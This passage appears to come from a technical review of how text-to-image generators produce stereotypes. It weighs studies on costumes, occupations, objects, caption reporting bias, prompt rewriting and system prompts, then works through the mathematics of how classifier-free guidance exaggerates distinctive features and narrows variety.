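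### Costumes that persist whatever people are doing

If a model treats costume as part of a nationality, the costume should remain when the activity changes. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*. They compared 13 countries that they class as the "Global South", including India, Egypt, Mexico and Papua New Guinea, with the United States, Britain and Australia. They define exoticism as over-representing certain features of a culture, often in place of accurate detail.

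Ghosh and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw 25 pictures for each combination of country and activity, such as cooking or playing golf. They then compared the CLIP embeddings of these pictures with those of a person from the same country doing nothing in particular. A similarity near 1 means that adding the activity hardly changed the picture. The average was 0.40 for the three Western countries and 0.74 for the other 13. Scores for those 13 ranged from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea, all well above the 0.42 for Britain and Australia.

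Ghosh and colleagues take a high score to mean that people wear the same outfit in every situation, but an embedding also reflects the background, pose and light. Two pictures of people outdoors in the same village could score high even if their clothes were quite different. The researchers' descriptions of the pictures are more direct evidence. In the pictures, Mexicans wore sombreros at home and at work, and Egyptians wore the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, in kitchens and on flights. Pictures for Sudan kept showing white robes and turbans, which the researchers accept are common there, though not the only clothes people wear.

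The images look alike across different prompts, so this is not narrowing in the strict sense. The similarity score also does not measure how far the clothing is from what people really wear, although modern Egyptians clearly do not wear a pharaoh's headcloth to cook.

Stereotyped features also appeared in images of people from Western countries. Adding the word "Indigenous" to the American and Australian prompts brought in feathered headgear and body ornaments across activities. When Ghosh and colleagues requested people wearing caps, Americans were shown in baseball caps, but Indigenous Americans still had feathers. Similarly, a picture of an Indian Muslim surgeon had a religious skull-cap, while one of a Hindu surgeon had a surgical cap. Because the prompt had specified caps, the feathers replaced something the user had requested rather than filling in a detail the user had left out. These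 are selected examples, and the study does not count how often such requests failed.

### Occupations, and requests that go against the stereotype

Failures of this kind have been known since the first widely used generators. In 2023, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues reported in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that Stable Diffusion usually drew "a white poor person" with darker skin, and drew an African man and his mansion as a man beside a hut. When the prompt described the man as wealthy, the model added a suit but still drew a hut.

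The same study is one of the few with a real-world baseline. Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with United States labour statistics for 2021. They labelled each face male or female, and white, Black or Asian, according to which group of real people had the closest average CLIP embedding. Every picture of a nurse, a housekeeper or a flight attendant was classified as female. Most American flight attendants are women, but far from all, so this is overshoot in frequency, which narrowing could also have produced.

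Race gave a different result. Of the generated software developers, 99% were white, compared with 56% of real ones. White people make up more than 56% of all American workers, so the 99% figure shows a badly skewed default toward white people rather than exaggeration of a trait that sets developers apart.

In American statistics, the white share is higher among cooks than among chefs, yet most of the generated cooks came out as non-white and most of the generated chefs as white. Exaggerating the real difference could not produce this result, because the generated difference runs in the opposite direction. It therefore lacks the "kernel of truth" in Bordalo and colleagues' model of stereotypes. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the pictures reflect a social association between whiteness and prestige. Their method is limited because CLIP can misclassify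 faces and the forced choice between three races leaves out many people. American statistics are also only one possible baseline for a model used worldwide.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a request can overcome a stereotype. The benchmark is based on pairs of sentences that people wrote to test language models for bias. A language model turned each pair into three prompts for the same scene. For example, the neutral prompt might describe a person sprinting on a track, while the stereotype prompt specifies a Black person and the anti-stereotype prompt specifies a white person. Qwen-Image drew each prompt three times, and a vision-language model then judged whether each picture showed the stereotypical attribute, the anti-stereotypical one, or neither.

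Among 1,831 such triplets, 52% of the neutral pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. These figures do not measure how often Qwen-Image stereotypes people in ordinary use, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 triplets and kept those whose neutral pictures already leaned towards the stereotype. According to one of their two judges, only about a third did. In a sample redrawn from new starting noise, 61% of the kept scenes still leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 9% of the rejected ones, so the lean was not just due to chance in the original noise.

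Many of the neutral prompts were also not fully neutral. Another language model checked 300 of the original candidates and found that only 37% of the scenes had no hint of either answer. A default in these scenes is therefore partly a response to cues in the wording.

The main finding concerns the explicit requests. The table groups the triplets by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype.

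| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Triplets | Stereotype request succeeds | Anti-stereotype request succeeds | Anti-stereotype request yields the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

Where the default is strongest, 97% of requests for the stereotype succeed, compared with 54% of requests for its opposite. The gap widens as the default gets stronger because requests for the stereotype almost always succeed when the model would have drawn it anyway. The success rate of requests for the opposite does not fall from one row to the next, so there is no sign that a stronger default makes the model less responsive to them. Both success rates are low in the first row, probably in part because some of the contrasts there, such as a person with or without autism, are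 hard to show in a picture.

A strong default does change how anti-stereotype requests fail. Two thirds of the failures then show the stereotype, whereas failures without a default usually show neither the requested attribute nor the stereotyped one. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man in every sample for "a woman mover helping with relocation". Stable Diffusion 3 did worse in the scenes where its own default was strongest. Only 38% of anti-stereotype requests succeeded there, and 48% of the pictures showed the stereotype.

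These failures can be identified without a real-world baseline, because the prompt specifies what every picture should contain. Measuring exaggeration under neutral prompts does require a baseline, which Dai and colleagues don't have. Most real movers are men, so a model that draws men for a neutral prompt may be exaggerating a little, a lot or not at all. The study establishes a default and shows how often it persists when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. Three pictures per prompt are too few to show much about narrowing.

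More capable models still appear to have these defaults. Dai and colleagues gave the neutral prompts to four generators, and a vision-language model scored the pictures from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extreme stereotype).

| Model | Average stereotype score | Pictures that match the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 77.9% |
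| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 3.16 | 98.2% |

GPT Image 2 has both the highest stereotype score and the best match with the prompt. It ranks first for stereotypes even though the scenes were chosen for Qwen-Image's defaults, and a second judge also ranked it first, but narrowly. Part of the reason may be that a picture has to show the scene before it can show the stereotype, which would make Stable Diffusion 3's stereotype score look better than it should. But Gemini matches the prompt almost as well as GPT Image 2 and has the lowest stereotype score, so a close match does not require a strong stereotype. Gemini's score is uncertain because it returned no picture for 21% of the requests, mostly ones about race, religion and professions. Nobody tested the explicit requests on GPT Image 2 or Gemini, so they might draw the woman mover correctly.

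*IMPLICIT-Bench* provides little evidence about nationality. It has only 35 nationality triplets, such as an Italian or an American beside a bowl of spaghetti, and the judges could seldom tell the person's nationality from the picture.

Dai and colleagues also tried to weaken Qwen-Image's defaults by having a language model rewrite the neutral prompts. A general instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered the average score from 3.39 to 3.01, but the share of pictures that matched the original scene also fell, from 87.5% to 76.4%. When the instruction named the exact stereotype to avoid, the score fell to 2.60 and 80.4% of pictures matched, but a developer would rarely know which stereotype to name for a new prompt.

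### Objects "for" a group

Naming a group in a prompt changes the pictures even when they show no people. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, used five generators to make pictures of eight kinds of object, including cars, laptops and teddy bears. Each prompt specified a single product with no people and named either one of nine groups, as in "car for women", or no group. Each model made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000 across the five models, and GPT-4o recorded eight attributes of each picture, such as colour and material.

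Pictures often became much less varied when a prompt named a group. All 20 laptops that FLUX.2 Pro drew for women were rose gold, and all 20 teddy bears that GPT Image-1 drew for Black people were chocolate brown. Twenty pictures from one prompt are enough to reveal this narrowing, because a model that drew rose gold laptops 80% of the time would produce 20 in a row only about 1% of the time.

Choi and colleagues found 852 cases in which all 20 pictures had the same value for an attribute. They describe this as 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and group, but there are only 360 of those. The percentage fits if the total is 3,200, the number of combinations of model, object, prompt and attribute when neutral prompts are included. Two of the eight attributes record whether there is writing on the object or behind it, so 20 pictures of toasters without writing could count as a case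 without showing a stereotype. The 26.6% figure therefore overstates how often naming a group leads to a single stereotyped design.

Images from neutral prompts were often just as uniform. GPT Image-1 drew a sedan every time when the prompt named no group, and a hatchback every time for a young adult's car. Its toasters were all silver when no group was named, and 90% of those for women were light pink. In such cases, naming a group replaced one default with another rather than causing the lack of variety. On average, the objects from neutral prompts most resembled those for middle-aged people and white people, and differed most from those for elderly people and women.

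Whether a pink toaster is an exaggeration depends on which real toasters it is compared with. Few of the toasters women own are pink, but a "toaster for women" could mean one marketed to women, and many more of those may be pink. A silver toaster would also not visibly reflect the words "for women". Several models made the group visible in cruder ways. GPT Image-1 wrote "Toaster for Elderly" on a toaster, and Qwen-Image printed Asian faces on laptop screens. Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro responded to "cup for women" with menstrual cups, which Choi and colleagues call the most extreme bias in the study, though this is also a reasonable reading of the phrase. The study has no figures for real products, so its evidence for narrowing is much stronger than its evidence for exaggeration.

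Stable Diffusion XL and Imagen 4 produced the most varied objects, but some of that variety came from failing to draw what the prompt described, as with the abstract concepts in *ACVA-Bench*. Stable Diffusion XL broke the rule requiring a single product and no people in 56% of its pictures, and Imagen 4 did so in 22%.

Choi and colleagues also added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts for cars and sofas on three models. The differences between groups shrank by 31% on average. The designs within each group became slightly more varied with FLUX.2 Pro but more alike with GPT Image-1, whose cars for men and cars for women converged on nearly the same design. The changes in variety were not statistically significant across the three models together, but the GPT Image-1 cars show that a fix can narrow the gap between men and women while reducing variety, which an audit that measured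 only the gap would count as a success.

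## What captions teach and what prompt rewriting adds

Captions leave out most of what a picture contains. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) examined 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled almost everything visible. Each photograph had about eight main objects on average, and a typical caption mentioned 2.7 of them. Researchers call this human reporting bias. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015), the most underreported object appeared in images about twice as often as captions mentioned it.

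*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) explains these omissions by the ordinary rules of communication, under which people try to be informative and brief, and so skip what a reader would assume anyway. Someone captioning a photograph of a man in jeans in Cairo has little reason to call him Egyptian, but might do so if he were wearing a robe.

Selective labelling of this kind would produce overshoot even if the image model had no faults. In the invented country used earlier, 10% of people wear traditional dress. Suppose that captions name the nationality in 60% of photographs with traditional dress but only 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 photographs, 60 with traditional dress and 45 without it would then be labelled with the nationality. A model that copies those 105 photographs perfectly will draw traditional dress 57% of the time. The contrast rule in the first section gave 55% for the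 same country, so a researcher counting costumes in the output could not tell whether a model was exaggerating or copying selectively labelled data.

The labelling rates in this example are made up. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring real rates for countries. They used a language model to find place names in the captions of three large English-language datasets, for 20 common subjects such as houses and flags. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could place, and Africa for 3.8%. South America's share was 1.8% in English captions but 26.4% in Spanish ones, so English captions about South America probably come disproportionately from outsiders, who may find a costume more worth mentioning than residents do. To test for selective labelling, the researchers would also have needed to check whether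 pictures whose captions name a country show more costumes than other pictures taken there. The best evidence on selective labelling concerns gender.

### The bias amplification paradox

A model trained to reproduce its data should have the same skews as the data, yet several studies have found stronger ones. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated why, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training images are public. For each of 62 occupations they sampled 500 training images whose captions mention the job. They also generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and had CLIP classify the people in both sets as men or women. They defined amplification as

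A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. If women make up 25% of the engineers in training and 10% of those generated, A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

But the prompts never mention gender, whereas 59.5% of the captions do, and they do so more often when the gender is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones. At those rates, if women were 20% of all the mechanics photographed, they would be only about 10% of the mechanics whose captions leave gender out. Since the prompt leaves it out too, a model that copied its training data faithfully would show women as about 10% of mechanics.

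Selective labelling thus strengthens stereotypes in two ways. When a prompt names a nationality, the model draws on the pictures that someone thought worth labelling with it. If the prompt omits gender, the model draws on pictures whose captions also omit it, which leaves out many of the unexpected cases because their captions state the gender.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts. They removed captions with explicit gender words, then looked for captions whose wording resembled the prompt. Wording matters because "president" in a caption may refer to the head of a company or a basketball team, whereas the short prompt mostly produced images of heads of state. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

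| What they compared (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Short prompts with all captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
| Short prompts with captions that have no gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Short prompts with similar captions that have no gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions match the prompts in both respects. This is a serious objection to any claim that a generator exaggerates its training data, because a researcher who compares its pictures of engineers with every training image of an engineer uses the wrong baseline.

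The 0.68 figure is less impressive than it looks because generated pictures matched the gender stated in a caption 98% of the time. This keeps amplification low regardless of what the model does when a caption doesn't state a gender. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05, and even those captions can contain hints such as clothing.

The objection doesn't account for everything either. Amplification averaged 4.35 points, but it fell to 1.11 for "a photo of the face of" and was still 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". The cause could be guidance, subtler mismatches in wording, or the text encoder, which OpenAI trained on data it never published. Seshadri and colleagues' average also excludes occupations that leaned one way in the training data and the other way in the output.

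A much larger audit, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), also points to the data. It used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in a public training set. A straight-line fit based on how often men and women appear alongside particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. However, because the line can have any slope, it would fit perfectly even if a model doubled every skew in its data. The result is good evidence that the data determine the direction of a category's skew, but it does not establish that models copy the size of that skew.

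Selective labelling also can't explain why a model would produce less variety than its labelled pictures contain. Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's images of particular countries looked realistic but covered far less than the full range of real images. Even if the captions fully explained the overshoot, users would still see it, because the captioned pictures themselves differ from real life.

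### When a model writes the captions

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on captions found on the web. Developers have since replaced many of those captions with synthetic ones, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, is a well-documented early case. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues wrote that human captions omit details such as the sink in a kitchen and the number, position and colour of objects. They built a captioner, a language model that describes a picture from its CLIP embedding. At first it skipped details as people do, so they trained it further on long descriptions that included backgrounds, colours and visible text. They trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones.

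Long captions should make clothing labels less selective, since they describe jeans as readily as robes. But they could make nationality labels more selective. The text that came with a photograph of an engineer in Cairo might mention Egypt, whereas a captioner given only the picture has no basis for mentioning it unless something in the picture looks Egyptian. The word "Egyptian" could then become more closely tied to costume than it was on the web. Counting nationality words in synthetic captions, separately for pictures with and without traditional dress, would test this.

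Captioners do guess. Betker and colleagues report that their captioner invented species names for plants and birds, and that this made DALL-E 3 unreliable at drawing particular species. *NOBODY Was There* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on photographs without people and collected 7,125 captions that mentioned a person anyway. About four in five of these first referred to the person as "person" or "someone", but some objects led to a more specific role, such as a driver or a lifeguard. Captions like these teach an image model what usually goes with the objects in a picture, as well as what the picture contains. The study covered only captioners, so how much of this reaches generated images is unknown.

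### From a short prompt to a long one

Because a model trained on long captions does worse on short prompts, Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand them. The program sends GPT-4 a fixed instruction followed by the user's prompt, and the image model draws the longer description that GPT-4 returns. The instruction was to make short prompts "extremely detailed and descriptive", in 15 to 80 words. In one of its worked examples, the user asks only for a man holding a sword, and the expanded prompt describes a pale figure with long white hair, standing in a dark forest with a glowing blade.

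Rewriting does make pictures match difficult requests more closely. On a standard set of such prompts, an automatic judge accepted 70.4% of the pictures DALL-E 3 made from the original prompts and 81.0% of those it made from the expanded versions. The judge compared both sets of pictures with the original prompts, so the added detail did not change the standard.

The language model may fill gaps in the prompt with stereotypes. Language models can caricature groups in text, as GPT-4 did when simulating personas. Rewriting can also turn a tendency into an instruction. An image model might draw men for 70% of short prompts about some job, but if the rewriter adds "a man", nearly every picture will show one. Rewriting may also be more effective at adding stereotypes than at removing them, since Qwen-Image followed requests for a stereotype far more reliably than requests against it in tests by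 Dai and colleagues.

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to specify more varied people. On an internal test of whether rewrites behaved as intended, the score rose from 60.8 to 64.0. A second pass by another language model raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without the second pass to limit delay and complexity. It acknowledged that the resulting mix of people might not match any real culture, and that early rewrites sometimes added people to scenes that had none.

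Varying who appears in a picture is different from varying how people of one nationality look. In Alsudais's study, OpenAI's rewriter had been tuned for diversity, but it still added "traditional" to half of the prompts that produced pictures of people in costume. Adding an ethnicity to a prompt might even make costumes more likely, if training captions mention ethnicity mainly when it is conspicuous in the picture.

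### Instructions inside the image model

In many newer systems, the text encoder is a language model with a system prompt, a fixed instruction that the developer places before the user's words. This instruction can change the numbers that the encoder passes to the image generator, even if the encoder does not write out a new prompt. Qwen-Image's instruction is to describe colours, shapes, sizes, textures and spatial relationships, and it does not mention people.

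In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether such instructions add to demographic skew. They wrote 1,024 prompts based on 256 occupations, ranging from "a botanist" to long descriptions by a language model, and had eight image models generate ten pictures for each prompt. A vision-language model classified the people shown by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score runs from 0, when every category is equally frequent, to 1. Because the score compares results with an even split, pictures that accurately reflect a real workforce could score badly.

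Park and colleagues found more skew in the four models with a built-in language model than in the four without one, but this comparison is unreliable. With one judge, SANA1.5, which has a language model, scored 0.862 and FLUX.1 Kontext, which doesn't, scored 0.842. With GPT-4o as judge, the order reversed, with SANA1.5 at 0.859 and FLUX.1 Kontext at 0.886. The models also differ in their training data and tuning, so even a consistent gap would not show that the language model caused the extra skew.

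Changing the instruction while leaving the image model alone is a much better test. The scores below are for the bare occupations.

| Instruction or prompt | Qwen-Image bias | SANA1.5 bias |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| General fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten for fairness | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

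Park and colleagues propose a method called FairPro. The built-in language model reads the user's prompt, works out which stereotypes it might evoke, and writes a new system prompt for that request. It must keep any attribute the user specified and vary the rest. FairPro lowered the bias score on both models and made the pictures for each prompt more varied. Qwen-Image's pictures matched their prompts as well as before, but SANA1.5's match score fell from 0.275 to 0.262. A general fairness instruction, written without reference to the user's prompt, made both models slightly worse.

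System prompts seem to shape the bias less strongly than Park and colleagues conclude. In their single run with fixed random seeds, deleting the default instruction lowered the scores by only 0.014 and 0.010, so nearly all of the skew must come from elsewhere. FairPro's larger effect is evidence that a well-chosen instruction can counteract a skew, not that the default instruction caused it.

They also had the language models put their internal representation of a prompt into words. The resulting descriptions matched the pictures on demographic attributes 64% of the time, which may be little better than chance. If descriptions and pictures each depicted men 70% of the time, independently of each other, they would agree on gender 58% of the time.

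Their long prompts are more direct evidence of what rewriting adds. A language model expanded "an agricultural scientist" into a description of a middle-aged man with a neat beard and glasses, and described a credit analyst as a woman in her late twenties. In one set of results, all six models had higher bias scores with the expanded prompts than with the bare occupations. Part of the increase may reflect reduced variety, because each occupation had only one expansion and all ten pictures had to follow it. A rewriter that wrote a new description each time might produce more varied pictures.

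### Rewriting in commercial systems

Asking for diversity in the prompt often replaces one uniform default with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) added such requests to prompts for five occupations, with ten pictures per condition. The share of women among Imagen 4's software engineers rose from 0% to 90%, and its chief executives went from all white to none white. Grok-2's software engineers changed from all men to all women. Ten pictures give only rough percentages, but swings this large are unlikely to be chance. Image models normally generate each picture independently, so a request for diversity cannot balance a set. A prompt rewriter could do better by choosing attributes at random in fixed proportions, though someone would have to decide on the proportions.

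It would also need to know which attributes to vary, and looking them up automatically has not worked well so far. When Dai and colleagues had the system search a database for a likely stereotype for each prompt, a combined score for bias and fidelity improved by at most 2.9 points, compared with up to 9.5 when they supplied the correct stereotype.

Outsiders often can't see the rewritten prompts in the largest commercial systems. Google's interface did not return them for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so Alsudais could not check whether they mentioned the costumes Gemini produced. The costumes could have come from a hidden rewriter, from the captions or from later tuning. Google could separate these causes by running the same prompts with any rewriting switched off.

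## How guidance during sampling pushes images past the average case

Guidance would exaggerate distinctive features even if every caption were neutral and nobody rewrote the prompt. Developers can't leave it out because, as Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, pictures sampled without it tend to be incoherent and stray from the prompt, even with large models, for reasons that remain unclear.

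### From two noise predictions to a target

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method in use today. During training they withhold the caption from time to time, so that one network learns to predict the noise in an image x both with the prompt, ε(x, c), and without it, ε(x). At each sampling step the program combines the two:

ε(x) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

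With w = 1, the formula gives the prediction with the prompt. With w = 3, the result is three times as far from the unprompted prediction as the prompted one is. Papers define w differently. Ho and Salimans use a value one lower, so 0 means no extra push. All figures below use the formula above.

Apart from its sign and scale, an accurate noise prediction is the slope of a log-probability, the direction in which the image would become more probable fastest. The combined prediction is therefore the slope of w log p(x|c) + (1 − w) log p(x), which is the logarithm of

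p(x|c)^w · p(x)^(1−w)

Here p(x|c) is the probability of the image given the prompt, and p(x) is its probability among all images. When w is above 1, the second exponent is negative, so an image loses weight for being common in general. Regrouping the terms makes this clearer:

p(x|c) × [p(x|c)/p(x)]^(w−1)

The first factor is what a base model would draw. The second is the ratio that measures distinctiveness, raised to a power. Their product is the contrast rule from Bordalo and colleagues' model of stereotypes, with θ = w − 1 and all images as the comparison group. A scale of w = 3 corresponds to θ = 2, the value that raised the share of traditional dress in the invented country from 10% to 93%. Training on reward scores has a target of the same form as the contrast rule.

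By Bayes' rule, the ratio is also proportional to p(c|x), the probability that an ideal classifier would assign to the prompt after seeing the picture. Guidance therefore favours pictures from which the prompt is easy to guess. A picture of a man in jeans on a Cairo street fits the prompt "an Egyptian person", but the prompt is hard to guess from it, so guidance shifts probability away from it and towards a picture of a man in a robe. Ho and Salimans illustrate the effect with three classes, each a cluster of points. As the guidance scale rises, each cluster moves away from the other two and shrinks into a smaller area.

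### A one-dimensional case

Suppose a single number x measures how ornate a person's clothes are. In the whole population, x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. Among members of some category, it is normal with mean 2 and variance 1. For w = 3, the logarithm of the target is, up to a constant,

−3(x − 2)²/2 + 2x²/8 = −1.25x² + 6x − 6

A normal distribution with mean m and variance v has log-probability −x²/(2v) + (m/v)x, again up to a constant. Matching the terms gives v = 0.4 and m = 2.4, so the clothes in the target are more ornate on average than the category's real clothes and vary less.

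Raising p(x|c) to the third power, without dividing by p(x), gives a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1/3, which is narrower than p(x|c) but has the same mean. A sampler that only favored the most probable images would keep producing the average member of the category, so the exaggeration comes entirely from dividing by p(x).

In the target, 74% of people have clothes more ornate than the category's true average, compared with 50% in real life. But extremely ornate clothes become rarer, with the share of people above x = 4 falling from 2.3% to 0.6%.

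The balance between exaggeration and narrowing depends on how varied the category is. If the category's variance were 4, like the population's, the target for w = 3 would have mean 6 and variance 4, a large exaggeration with no narrowing. If the category's mean were 0, like the population's, and its variance 1, the target would narrow without overshooting. With the original numbers, the target's mean cannot exceed 2.67 at any guidance scale, because the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) peaks there.

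### What samplers draw instead

Real samplers do not draw from this target, because at every step they apply the formula to the probabilities of noisy images. Weighting the probabilities after adding noise gives a different result from weighting them before.

Bradley and Nakkiran prove this for both standard kinds of sampler, one that adds fresh noise as it runs and one that is deterministic. Their first example has a category with variance 1 in a population with variance 2, both with mean 0. For w = 3 the target's variance is 0.5, but the noisy sampler gives 0.39 and the deterministic sampler 0.25. In their second example, the population consists of two clusters far apart, centred on −3 and 3. The target for either cluster is almost identical to the cluster itself, so in theory guidance should change nothing. Both samplers still miss the cluster's true centre, because the clusters overlap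 when the images are noisy, and guidance then pushes samples away from the other cluster.

The same method gives an exact answer for the ornate clothes with the deterministic sampler.

| w | Power alone: mean (variance) | Target: mean (variance) | Deterministic sampler: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 (1.00) | 2.00 (1.00) | 2.00 (1.00) |
| 2 | 2.00 (0.50) | 2.29 (0.57) | 2.76 (0.25) |
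| 3 | 2.00 (0.33) | 2.40 (0.40) | 3.00 (0.06) |
| 5 | 2.00 (0.20) | 2.50 (0.25) | 3.00 (0.004) |

In this example, the sampler does miss the target, as the objection says, but the error increases the exaggeration. At a guidance scale of w = 3, the sampler overshoots two and a half times as far as the target does and produces much less variety. Most of the overshoot is already present at w = 2, and raising the scale further mainly makes the images more alike.

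In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for categories on the outer edge of a population made up of several clusters. From the same starting noise, guidance always moves the sample further outwards than ordinary sampling does. They also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 100 prompts and found that a higher guidance scale gave larger values in the compressed images, which decoded to oversaturated colours. The garish look of many generated pictures is therefore probably another form of overshoot, unrelated to any social category.

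### Whether the effect survives in high dimensions

Images have many thousands of dimensions, and results in one dimension may not carry over to them. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) argue that overshoot largely disappears in high dimensions. They divide sampling into two periods. Early on, the noisy image could still end up in any class, and guidance moves it towards the requested one faster. Later, the image clearly belongs to that class, so the prompt adds no information and the difference between the predictions with and without it is zero. The details form in this second period, so guidance does not change them.

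For two clusters in d dimensions, they prove that the final distribution becomes exactly right as d goes to infinity. When d is finite, the mean still overshoots and the variance shrinks, but the relative overshoot falls in proportion to 1/√d, so a hundred times as many dimensions reduce it tenfold. In their simulations, the overshoot was clear with 2 dimensions and almost absent with 200. In four real image models, the gap between the two predictions also rose and then fell during sampling, as the theory implies.

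The proof assumes that the distance between the clusters grows with the number of dimensions, so nearly every dimension helps to tell the classes apart. This assumption fits dogs and lorries well but Egyptians and Belgians poorly, since many of them would be impossible to tell apart in a photograph. In the example of the ornate clothes, one could add ten thousand dimensions, such as lighting and background, in which the category does not differ from the population. The two predictions would agree on all of them, so the guided sampler would treat them as ordinary sampling does, and the clothes would still end up with mean 3. High dimension alone therefore does not prevent exaggeration when a category differs from the rest in only a few respects.

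The theory also assumes that both predictions are exact. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) doubt that the unprompted prediction is exact, because pictures generated without a prompt are visibly worse. They model the unprompted prediction as a single broad cluster and the category as several smaller ones, such as different kinds of costume. In this model, the gap between the predictions persists to the end of sampling.

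For this case they derive the exact distribution of the guided samples. Guidance overshoots by multiplying each small cluster's distance from the general average by w, which exaggerates whatever is special about each kind. It also narrows the results, up to a limit they derive, by shifting weight towards one point, the image the model would generate from a starting noise of exactly zero. Both effects appeared in tests on large pretrained models, with only limited collapse towards that point. The disagreement with Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues is therefore about how good the unprompted prediction is, and the evidence suggests that it is coarse in current models.

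### Three stages of lost variety

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) uses a similar model to work out when variety disappears. While the image is mostly noise, the prediction reflects only the average of everything the prompt could mean. Guidance strengthens the pull towards that average and moves the point of attraction to w times its original distance from the centre. In the middle of sampling, images separate into kinds. Guidance does not divert an image already heading for a rare kind at this stage, but the early pull has left few such images. Near the end, guidance draws images of the same kind closer together, which removes the fine differences between them.

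Their experiments with real models are consistent with the theory. For a prompt about a clean bathroom, a high guidance scale in the early steps produced mostly large windows and cool colours, while a low early scale produced more varied layouts. For a futuristic city, they ran the sampler halfway, added small disturbances and let it finish. When they raised the scale for the late steps, the flying cars were nearly identical, and the average squared difference between the pictures was 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 when the scale stayed low. Each result comes from a single prompt, so these are illustrations of the theory more than tests of it.

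Neither this account nor the one by Pfrommer and colleagues settles what happens to a rare but distinctive feature, such as traditional dress worn by one person in ten. Jin, Shi and Gu show that guidance makes the rarer of two kinds even rarer, which suggests that traditional dress would disappear. But their proof assumes that both kinds are equally far from the general average, and Pfrommer and colleagues assume the same about their clusters. That assumption doesn't fit this example, because ordinary clothes are close to the average and traditional dress is far from it.

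If robes and ordinary clothes are two clusters on a line, the extra push from guidance is always towards robes. Robes are ten times as frequent in the country as elsewhere, so the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) rises steadily towards them at every noise level. A deterministic sampler with w above 1 must therefore draw robes at least as often as the same sampler with w = 1. The size of any increase depends on details that the simple formula leaves out.

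### Guidance and the share of each group

The best experiments on this question measure gender. *Stay Fair!* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a generator's total bias into two parts. Model bias is the gap between a group's desired share of the outputs and its share at a reference guidance scale, usually w = 1. Guidance bias is any further change in that share as the scale moves away from the reference.

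The first experiment used a toy data set in which every true share was known. Handwritten digits stood for occupations and the colours red and green for gender, with red making up between 20% and 80% of a digit's examples. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the generated shares differed from the training data by about 2 percentage points. As w rose, each digit's majority colour became more common, and about two thirds of the increase came between the two lowest scales, an early jump also seen with the ornate clothes.

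We can't tell from this result alone whether the drift comes from contrast or from a preference for the majority, because the colours were balanced overall and each digit's majority colour was also its distinctive one. A second experiment comes closer to separating the two. Kim and colleagues switched to an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier supplies the push, and trained one classifier on the original data and another on data with the colours reversed. The same image model then drifted in opposite directions depending on the classifier, so the direction comes from the guidance signal, whatever the majority is.

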